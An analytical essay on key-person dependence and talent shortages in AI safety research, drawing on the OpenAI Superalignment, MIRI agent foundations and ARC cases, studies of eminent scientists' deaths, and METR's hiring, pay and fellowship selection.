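Some people who leave government stay in the field. Kelly went to Anthropic after running the American institute. Irving's new organisation, if it grows as planned, would create far more supervised jobs than one lead usually can. Grosse-Holz brought her experience from London to the AI Office in Brussels, which was only beginning to build a safety unit. Employers who lose leads to government may therefore get some of them back, with experience of testing many companies' models. Counting everyone who has left, including less prominent people, would show how often that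 happens.

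## What happens to a research agenda when its lead leaves?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) lost its founder, Paul Christiano, when he joined the American government in April 2024. A team or research agenda has key-person dependence if it would falter without one particular person. ARC had good reason to worry about this because its agenda was largely Christiano's idea.

An agenda can depend on its lead because nobody else knows what she knows. If the lead in the invented project about AI agents' reports had left after the second experiment, her successor would probably have followed her written rule and dropped the idea. The lead carried on because of a junior's remark, which might not have been in anyone's notes. A successor can't learn that kind of judgment from documents. Geoffrey Irving, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who are setting up a new organisation called Resolution, write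 that people learn through long experience and intensive mentorship which theorems to prove and which experiments to run.

Funding and hiring can also depend on a lead's reputation. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for John Wentworth's apprentice mainly because it trusted Wentworth, so the grant would have made little sense without him. Resolution expects to attract leading theorists partly because of Irving's and Murfet's reputations. Inside a large company, a senior lead also protects her team. She can ask for computing power in meetings her juniors don't attend, and other managers may defer to her because of her rank.

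### Superalignment

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. Leike explained on a podcast, AXRP's *24* (2023), that they wanted to work out how to align superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement, to use over the four years. Most of the company's earlier alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

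The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in mid-May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company (Fortune, 2024).

The team was in trouble before its leads left, which makes this a less clear case of key-person dependence than it first appears. Leike said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed, and Fortune reported that OpenAI never kept its 20% promise. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, report that he accused the company of putting products ahead of safety when he left. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* describes his earlier disagreements with its leadership. Three other people who worried about AI risk had already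 left: William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI reportedly fired for leaking information. Fortune listed all three the day after the leads resigned.

The team had probably also lost its protection months before its leads left. In November 2023 Sutskever joined other board members in firing Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was back in charge within days. After that, Sutskever, the chief scientist, would have been badly placed to ask Altman for computing power.

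So the lack of support seems to have driven out at least one of the leads, and the leads' exit then gave OpenAI an occasion to close the team. The company still had 25 people who knew the work, and it could have promoted one of them or hired a new lead. OpenAI is unlikely to have closed the team because the idea failed, since ten months is about a fifth of the time it had given the team.

OpenAI had kept its alignment team after an earlier change of lead. Christiano led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and did foundational work on training models with human feedback, according to the OpenAI Foundation. After he left, Leike came to lead the team, which still worked on human feedback. But by then the company had a commercial reason to continue that work, because human feedback makes a chatbot more pleasant to use and easier to sell. Superalignment was about systems that didn't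 exist yet, so no product depended on it.

Much of the Superalignment work moved to a rival, Anthropic. The plan had been to train AI systems to do alignment research, and Leike now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, where AI agents do that research. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, whom Fortune named that August among the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, worked on Anthropic's 2026 experiments with automated researchers. Another Anthropic project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, is named after an idea the Superalignment team introduced in 2023, using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. OpenAI lost the most from the breakup, but the field also lost some months of work and whatever the 25 would have achieved together.

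### MIRI's agent foundations team

At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the leaders stayed but lost confidence in the research. In 2013, MIRI's main focus became agent foundations, the attempt to build a mathematical theory of how minds reason, make choices and change themselves. From 2017 to 2020 the institute concentrated on a more engineering-heavy programme. Nate Soares, who was then in charge, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, but by 2023 it was making no effort to expand that team, according to its January 2024 strategy update.

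By then Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought nobody would solve alignment in time. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, and Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, became chief executive at about the same time (MIRI (2024)). Lisa Thiergart, the research lead who had come through MATS, disagreed in a footnote to the strategy update. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that MIRI could draw on its agent foundations experience to support regulation.

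In June 2024 MIRI announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, no longer expected its work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both.

The decision came from a change of strategy by two people whose support the team depended on, not from a lack of money. At the end of 2024 MIRI had $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years at roughly $8 million a year. Five researchers costing $200,000 each per year would have used about an eighth of that annual spending. The researchers had not quit, and MIRI called some of their work stellar in its announcement.

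The researchers lost research time. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) writes that the decision process, followed by a search for grants and jobs, used up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He had been out of work for over a month and had no grant. He kept working on his main question, which was when an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe, and asked readers to support him on Patreon. One reader pointed out that he would need hundreds of supporters at his highest donation level to earn a salary.

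The agenda did resume in 2026, when Resolution took on a team of five to continue it, including Demski and his former MIRI colleague Scott Garrabrant. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes three projects, which are about how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and better foundations for game theory. Gillen agrees with MIRI's old leaders that the work probably won't be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he thinks delaying superintelligence matters more. But he also thinks it is worth continuing to add to what people will need to know.

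Reviving agent foundations takes people and time but little equipment, and the team can build on a long public record of papers and posts. A project that depended on a company's unreleased model would be much harder to restart two years later at a different employer. Demski left MIRI tired of secret work, partly because it gets no outside feedback, and he planned to publish more. Secrecy also makes an agenda harder to inherit, because nobody outside the organisation can learn it.

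### ARC without its founder

ARC continued for two years without Christiano and may have done better work than before. It aims to explain mathematically why a neural network behaves as it does, then use the explanation to predict behaviour too rare to show up in tests.

Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold at once, and that each holds once in a million cases. The chance of a catastrophe is then

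10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18).

A tester running the model on random inputs would need about 10^18 runs to see it happen once. Someone who understood the model's structure could measure each condition separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in all. Real models are far more complicated, and ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes explanations that algorithms would read and that people would not be expected to understand.

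ARC had few staff when Christiano left. It had paused hiring three months earlier, in January 2024, so his exit can't explain the pause. The research continued under Jacob Hilton. Three ARC posts from September and October 2024 are on LessWrong, including Hilton's overview of how the parts of the agenda fit together. The following spring David Matolcsi, who had previously worked at ARC, published three posts about obstacles the agenda faced.

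In 2025 ARC adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs with the same amount of computing. A researcher who first came to ARC as an intern in 2022 wrote that it was making the fastest progress he had seen there, and he gave the new goal most of the credit. ARC had previously had no particular standard for judging whether its methods were good enough, but now its researchers could check a method by experiment or proof. They had a method that worked for a simple geometric problem, and they believed they had another for neural networks with random weights.

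One insider's impression is weak evidence, and the same progress might have come sooner with Christiano there. The method for random networks also came from an appendix to a paper ARC had published while he was in charge, so his successors were partly working through ideas he had left them. But they chose the new goal while he was in government, a decision people would normally expect a founder to make.

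Christiano returned to ARC in the second half of 2026. He is again its executive director, and is one of five full-time researchers listed on its team page. He still advises the American centre for testing AI, according to his website (Christiano). A lead who moves to another employer can come back, and the organisation may be stronger than if he had stayed.

### When eminent scientists die

These cases don't isolate the effect of a lead's exit, because leads tend to leave when something else is wrong. Leike left over a disagreement that was already hurting his team. Sudden deaths usually have nothing to do with how the research is going, so economists have used them to measure what a leading scientist contributes to other people's work.

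*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) compares the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who stayed alive. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The size of the drop depended on how close the co-author's topics were to the dead scientist's, and much less on whether the two had worked in the same place, which suggests that co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas.

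Eminent scientists have many co-authors, so a loss of 5% to 8% for each one adds up. Across 50 co-authors, it would equal the whole output of 2.5 to 4 people every year. The study also measures something milder than the end of a team, because most established co-authors have their own posts and grants, whereas a junior researcher on a dissolved team may have neither.

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compares the small research areas around 452 eminent life scientists who died early with similar areas whose leading scientist lived. After the death, the scientist's collaborators published less in the area. Scientists who had never worked with the person who died published about 8% more, which made up for the collaborators' decline within five years. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become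 highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive.

The two studies are compatible. The people closest to a leading scientist suffer a lasting loss when the scientist leaves, while the subject may gain from new people with other ideas. For alignment, this is an argument against trying to preserve every agenda. If MIRI's leaders were right about agent foundations, the researchers working on it would have done more good by changing subject.

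A lead who moves to a rival, unlike one who dies, carries on working, so her ideas aren't lost to the field. Her closest colleagues can follow her, as some of Leike's did, and her old employer then loses more people than it usually would after a death, though the field may lose very little. She can also answer questions from the people she left behind, unless her contract or the rivalry between the companies prevents it. When Leike left, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company, under threat of losing their shares, though it later told former employees that it wouldn't enforce them.

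Newcomers also get less of an opening when a lead moves. Leike is no less eminent at Anthropic than he was at OpenAI, so anyone reluctant to challenge his approach still has the same reason to hold back. Christiano may have left more of an opening when he went into government, because he stopped running a research programme. Even then, ARC's own staff changed its direction, rather than newcomers.

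Alignment may also have too few outsiders for this effect to occur. Biomedical research has thousands of funded groups, and some of them can move into a neighbouring area when its leader dies. A reader of MIRI's strategy update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach to the core of the alignment problem, and that many of them had similar assumptions. If one of them stops, years could pass before anyone else takes up their question.

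### Which safeguards help?

Co-leads can protect an agenda when one of them leaves, but Superalignment lost both of its co-leads in a week. Suppose each co-lead has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. If their reasons are unrelated, there is a 4% chance that both leave in the same year. If half of each one's risk comes from a quarrel with the company that would drive out both, that chance rises to about 11%. Having two leads therefore protects a team well against illness or a better job offer, but badly against a dispute with their employer.

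ARC was better prepared because Hilton already knew the agenda and could take over when Christiano left. Neel Nanda likewise took over interpretability at Google DeepMind when its lead stepped down, and two professors kept NYU's group going after Sam Bowman left. A successor who is already on the team needs practice making the lead's decisions, but doesn't need the same title. The lead could test whether the successor is ready by going away for a month and letting the successor decide which experiments to stop.

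An agenda is safer still if several organisations work on it. Irving, who has worked on debate between AI systems, has moved from OpenAI to Google DeepMind, the British institute and now Resolution. Others from the institute's alignment team are going with him, so the institute loses much more than one scientist. But research on debate doesn't depend on the institute, because the NYU group had also taken it up.

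Written agendas help, but they go out of date. In 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote that much of what the team now considered central was missing from both Hilton's overview and Matolcsi's posts, the older of which dated only from October 2024. Stating a goal that others can check has been met seems more useful than describing the whole plan. For example, ARC can give an academic a type of network and ask for a method that beats random testing, and the academic can tell whether it works without asking Christiano.

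Other parts of ARC's agenda still depend on a few people. The researcher said the most neglected part is the question of what to align a model to, because it requires a good grasp of both ARC's methods and alignment in general, which few people have. He also said that continued failure to find good simple examples for another part would be a huge red flag. Such statements help a successor, who would otherwise have to guess when the founder would have given up.

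Having several funders would have helped the MIRI team more than a better document would have. Its researchers had one employer, and when two people there changed their minds, everyone had to start looking for money at the same time. Suppose a funder has a 10% chance of losing interest in an agenda each year. Over three years, a team with one funder has a 27% chance of losing all its funding. With three such funders who decide independently, the chance of losing at least one is 61%, but the chance of losing all three is only 2%. Funders in a small field talk to each other, so the true figure would be higher. Having several funders also means writing more applications and reports, which a team of five may find hard to manage.

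Resolution has taken some of these precautions. A handful of research directors will report to Irving but have substantial freedom over their area's direction, culture and hiring, so an area could continue if he left. Its founders want many different approaches in one organisation because they expect researchers to make faster progress if they talk every day. They acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else.

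Resolution's only funder to start with is Coefficient Giving, which has promised $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring success and on how much computing Resolution needs (Resolution). Resolution is counting on Irving's and Murfet's reputations to attract theorists, so if either left early, it could lose recruits and part of the grant. Its founders intend to look for other funders once they have shown that their approach works.

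## Is the shortage caused by funding and hiring criteria?

Resolution has plenty of money, but its founders still expect to compete with every other employer for the same few people, which suggests a shortage of candidates. Employers' and funders' decisions about how much to pay, whose recommendations to trust and how many applicants to reject can also leave positions empty while capable people are looking for work.

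In the strict economic sense, there is a shortage of research leads if employers want to hire more of them at the going rate of pay than are willing to do the job. An employer who can't find a lead because it offers half the going rate is not evidence of a shortage. Normally a shortage soon ends, because employers raise their offers, which attracts some candidates and makes some employers give up. In 1959 the economists Kenneth Arrow and William Capron, writing about American engineers and scientists, explained that a shortage can last for years if demand keeps growing and employers are slow to raise pay, because offers then keep lagging behind demand.

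Suppose that, if pay stayed the same, the number of research leads employers wanted would grow by 30% a year and the number available by 15%. Suppose too that each 1% rise in pay narrows the gap by 1%. Pay then has to rise by about 15% a year to stop the gap from growing. If employers raise pay by 0.5% a year for every 1% of the gap, they will raise it that fast only once the gap reaches 30%, and the gap will stay there until demand grows more slowly. If employers reacted twice as fast, the gap would settle at 15%.

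A shortage like this should raise pay faster for leads than for similar workers, leave funded posts unfilled, and cause employers to accept people they would once have rejected.

### Half a million dollars at METR

In the summer of 2026, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, became the best-known example of an organization short of people rather than money. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article, reported in its headline that $500,000 a year wasn't enough to hire people in AI safety. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, had told Business Insider that METR could raise the money it needed but was held back by the supply of people. METR had 35 staff, and she ideally wanted it to be many times larger.

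The well-known salary figure comes from a job advert in which METR (2026) offered $285,548 to $503,116 for a "Member of Technical Staff" and was open to paying exceptional researchers much more. The advert also took applications for research lead posts, but METR was mainly hiring for the team that runs its standard tests on new models. For that team, it valued skill in software and in carrying out research more than skill in research science. The figure therefore mostly reflects the pay for a good contributor rather than a research lead.

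METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, is more positive about hiring. METR credited "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors, and said it had hired excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes, and an experienced chief operating officer. METR wrote the report for its supporters, so it had reason to sound successful. Barnes could still be right, since an organisation can hire well and still want many more people. But an employer that wants to be several times larger will feel short of people at almost any salary.

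METR's pay has risen roughly as Arrow and Capron would expect. Around the end of 2023, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By mid-2026, the bottom of its range for technical staff was 81% higher and the top was 38% higher.

A pay premium for leads is harder to find. In December 2025 METR advertised for a Research Stream Lead at $250,000 to $450,000, the same range as in its advert for a *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* at about the same time. In 2026 its lowest salary for a cloud engineer was the same as for a researcher. That September, however, it advertised for a computer forensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583, according to *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a scathing blog post about the advert. METR seems to have raised pay for all its technical staff, and to have gone higher still for one unusual skill. This is only weak evidence that METR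 wasn't paying extra for leads, because the ranges are wide enough that leads may in practice start near the top.

Chris Painter, METR's president, said its pay was close to that of AI companies but came without stock. METR could offer higher salaries to make up for that. Suppose it had to add $200,000 a year to each offer to attract five more leads, and its 35 existing staff then expected the same raise. Its wage bill would rise by $8 million a year, or $1.6 million for each new lead, on top of their ordinary salaries. An employer can reasonably refuse to pay that and still truthfully say that it can't find people.

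Some people move for other reasons. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he was joining METR because he thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. Painter expected more company staff to follow if governments set clear rules for outside audits.

### How careful hiring leaves posts empty

An employer that pays the going rate can still create its own shortage by screening carefully. Suppose 1,000 people apply for research posts and 5% of them, or 50, could become leads. The employer gives everyone a test that 70% of those 50 pass, along with 10% of everybody else. That leaves 35 capable people and 95 others, so only 27% of those who pass are capable. The employer then gives them a second, equally accurate and independent test. On average, 24.5 capable people and 9.5 others pass it. Now 72% of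 the remaining candidates are capable, but the employer has rejected just over half of the 50 capable applicants.

This employer would not notice a shortage, because 34 people passed both tests and it had only ten posts to fill. An employer with five posts and 100 applicants would notice one, because on average only 3.4 people would pass both tests. One or two posts would stay empty, even though the employer had rejected two or three capable applicants. Its managers would then complain that candidates did not meet their standards, as many managers did to MATS in 2025.

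Whether this is too cautious depends on how much harm a bad hire does. Of the 1,000 applicants, about 96 pass the first test and fail the second, and 10.5 of them are capable. Hiring all 96 makes sense for the employer only if a good hire helps more than eight times as much as a bad one hurts. A manager with no spare time for supervision could easily decide against it. Hiring them might still be reasonable for the field as a whole, because a future lead will train people who work elsewhere, and the employer gets none of that benefit.

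Employers can use more than two tests. METR's *Careers* lists a coding test, take-home work, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial that usually lasts about two days, although METR often uses only some of these. Five independent tests, each as accurate as those in the made-up example, would pass eight of the 50 capable people and almost nobody else. Real tests overlap, so an employer learns less from each extra one and rejects fewer good people.

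One employer's hiring mistakes matter little if the others make different ones. If a capable person applies to four employers, and each independently has a 51% chance of rejecting her, all four will reject her about 7% of the time. But if all four rely on the opinions of the same few senior people, they will tend to make the same mistakes. If their decisions always matched, the chance of all four rejecting her would be 51%. Alignment hiring is probably somewhere in between. Employers rely heavily on trusted colleagues' recommendations, and METR advertised a $21,000 bonus for referrals of research engineers and scientists. Someone who has worked with an applicant for a year surely knows more about her than an interviewer learns in an afternoon, but outsiders rarely have a colleague whom these employers trust.

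Employers also choose their other requirements. METR wants its technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, though it can usually sponsor a visa. Its advert for a Research Stream Lead looked for public work closely related to METR's own and for some outstanding achievement, such as a successful start-up or widely used open-source software. Around the end of 2023, it required research scientists to have played a major part in just one machine learning project. The jobs differ, so METR may not have raised its standards, but there is no sign that it lowered them, as an employer in a severe shortage eventually should.

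### Fellowships with empty places

Fellowships provide the best evidence that selection is too strict. Zurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reviewed about three years of writing on hiring in the field. Citing her own research, unpublished at the time, she reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that many also leave places empty. Two tests of the kind described above would pass 34 of 1,000 applicants, so a programme with 40 places would leave six empty while turning away 25 people who could have become leads. Empty places therefore don't prove that the applicants were weak.

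Zurek thinks many of these rejections are due to chance. Some programmes receive thousands of applications for each cohort, so reviewers have little time for any one of them, and even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well. Programmes that seem similar, such as Astra and MATS, may also want different people. She suggests that programmes tell rejected candidates when they met the bar, and that those who nearly got into one programme go straight to an interview at another. Both changes would take little effort, and the second would help most if programmes wrongly reject different people.

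Low acceptance rates make the field look harder to enter than it is, because they are calculated per application, not per person. Someone who applies to five programmes with a 3% chance at each has a 14% chance of getting into at least one. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026, three to four times the number of technical staff McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. Strict fellowship admissions may leave the field with fewer research leads in 2031, but they can't explain why organisations lack supervisors now, when so many newcomers are getting in.

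### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

Funding can be hard for a new lead to get even when the total is large. Zurek cites an estimate by Julian Hazell, formerly of Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety. Together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total is $300 million, each of them is responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $42,000. A grantmaker giving away $10 million a year in grants of that size would have to make about 240 of them, or roughly one every working day, in addition to reviewing the applications that fail.

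Grantmakers with so little time will prefer large grants to organisations they already know. An unknown founder with an unusual idea takes the most work to assess and asks for the least money. Hazell says that grantmakers often pass up promising opportunities because they lack capacity. Jake Mendel, who works on technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, told people who wished Coefficient Giving did something else that "we don't have enough capacity to think about it much".

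Funders' preference for existing research directions would do less harm if AI safety had many funders with different preferences, but it depends largely on one. Zurek thinks that Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money in the field, and that constraints on its position keep it from funding some whole groups of projects. A founder it turns down may have nowhere else to ask for a comparable sum. Coordinal closed after Coefficient Giving turned it down.

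More grantmakers would help, and foundations are hiring them. Longview Philanthropy grew from four to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. But people who can judge a research agenda could often lead one. A grantmaker in AI governance told Zurek that the field usually loses a great deal when a senior person moves into grantmaking, possibly more than it gains. Partly for this reason, foundations hire young people and let them learn. Mendel thinks even junior grantmakers can be useful, because Coefficient Giving's strategy for technical work is still underdeveloped.

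A lack of funding should make a shortage of leads look smaller, because founders who don't get grants don't advertise jobs that would be counted as vacancies. They also don't get practice running a team. If funders backed more founders, employers would report a worse shortage at first, but the field would have more leads several years later.

### Supervision that nobody may use

In a large company, senior managers usually decide how many people each team may employ, so a safety team can reach its limit while its leads still have time to supervise more people. John Teichman came across organisations like this in the 2025 MATS interviews. If ten leads at one company each supervise five people but could supervise seven, the field loses supervised work for 20 people. The company would still report no shortage because it has no vacancies. A small non-profit can have the opposite problem, with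 vacancies but nobody to supervise the people who fill them.

The leads can use some of their spare time to mentor fellows paid by someone else. This may partly explain why MATS finds so many willing mentors. Nobody has published figures on how many leads are in this position, and those on fast-growing teams such as Anthropic's probably aren't.

### Why employers leave funded posts open

Employers can point out that their funded posts are still empty. An organisation that leaves a post open for months gives up work it wants done, so its managers must think that hiring any of the people they rejected would have been worse than hiring nobody.

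Strict hiring criteria could easily be justified. Suppose a lead has 14 hours a week for supervision and divides them equally among seven people. If one leaves and the replacement needs six hours, the other six people get 80 minutes each instead of two hours, and their work suffers too. Mistaken alignment research can also do damage. If an unsupervised junior researcher reports that a training method stops a model from deceiving people, but the result comes from a bug in the scoring code, a developer may rely on a method that doesn't work.

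This is a good reason to be careful about hiring juniors, and it explains why more money wouldn't quickly produce more leads at an organisation like METR. It is a weaker defence of the hiring tests. Managers see how the people they hired turned out but rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done, so they can discover that their standards are too low but seldom that they are too high. Kahneman, by contrast, had statistics from the training school to correct his faith in his interviews.

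### Too few generalists

Another possible explanation is that generalists are scarcer than researchers. These are the programme managers, operations staff, chiefs of staff, founders and others who make organisations work. In the spring of 2026, people launching a training programme for generalists argued that the field had more good technical and policy ideas than people able to carry them out. In their experience, a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts may attract hundreds of applicants but only a handful, or none, who meet the basic requirements. They counted about 20 research fellowships and only about seven for everybody else. They had a programme to promote, but Zurek, who came to field-building through another fellowship, also finds that senior operations staff are among the hardest people to hire.

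A research post can attract dozens of qualified applicants even when leads are scarce, since most of those applicants are probably juniors. A shortage of operations staff may contribute to the shortage of leads. Suppose a lead spends 12 hours a week on recruitment, budgets and visas, and a good head of operations takes on half of that work. The lead could then supervise three more people at two hours a week each. Ten leads could supervise 30 more, about as many as four new leads with seven juniors each. Good operations staff are also hard to find, but they shouldn't need five years to learn tasks such as payroll.

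Pay and status may be keeping people out of leadership. Zurek says that founding or running an AI safety organisation often brings no more reward than technical research, despite far more risk and responsibility. If she is right, some of the missing leads already work in the field but prefer to do research, and higher pay for leading would tempt some of them. Zurek also warns that a missing leader can be hard to see from outside. When a leader leaves, a researcher may take over out of duty, which leaves the organisation short a researcher but with no leadership vacancy to report.

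Hiring criteria also contribute to this shortage. Zurek wrote that hardly any pools of experienced field-builders exist outside AI safety. When one reader questioned this, she explained that such people exist, but that she knew of no obvious group or job title to look for. Another reader still called the claim astounding, because the environmental, labour and social justice movements employ tens of thousands of organisers, and suggested that employers weren't looking in the right places. Zurek and her critic may both be right, but an employer that requires every candidate to already know AI safety well rules out nearly all of those organisers.

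### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can all be true at once, at different employers. They do predict different things.

| If the main cause is | One should see |
|---|---|
| Few people able to lead research | Rejected finalists rarely lead good research later, and higher pay mostly moves leads between employers |
| Pay that is too low | Higher offers bring in leads from universities and software companies |
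| Selection that is too strict | Many rejected finalists go on to lead good research elsewhere |
| Too few grantmakers | New funders quickly find strong founders whom others had turned down or never assessed |
| Headcount limits | Leads at large employers have supervision time to spare |
| Too few generalists | Leads supervise more people after their organisation hires managers and operations staff |

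Pay is the easiest factor to check, because employers publish salary ranges. A useful dataset would compare pay for leads and contributors at the same organisations over several years, and record where each new lead came from. METR's adverts cover only one employer. The forecast is clearer for government, where an institute that can't pay more than £145,000 can have a lasting shortage of leads even if there are plenty worldwide.

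Employers know whom they rejected in the final round, so they could check their own selection by looking up what those people were doing two or three years later. This would take little work, but the results would be biased, because a rejected candidate who never gets a team can't show that she would have led one well.

A funder could remove that bias by paying for a trial. It would randomly pick 50 people who passed an employer's first test but failed the second, and have them do research for six months, since employers say that three is often too short to judge independence. In the made-up example, 11% of such people are capable, so about five of the 50 would do well, compared with about one if the true share were 2%. If the funder concluded that hiring was too strict whenever three or more succeeded, it would be wrong about one time in twelve in either case. The trial would cost about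 $7 million at METR's lowest advertised salary. It would also occupy seven leads for half a year, so several organisations would probably have to share it.
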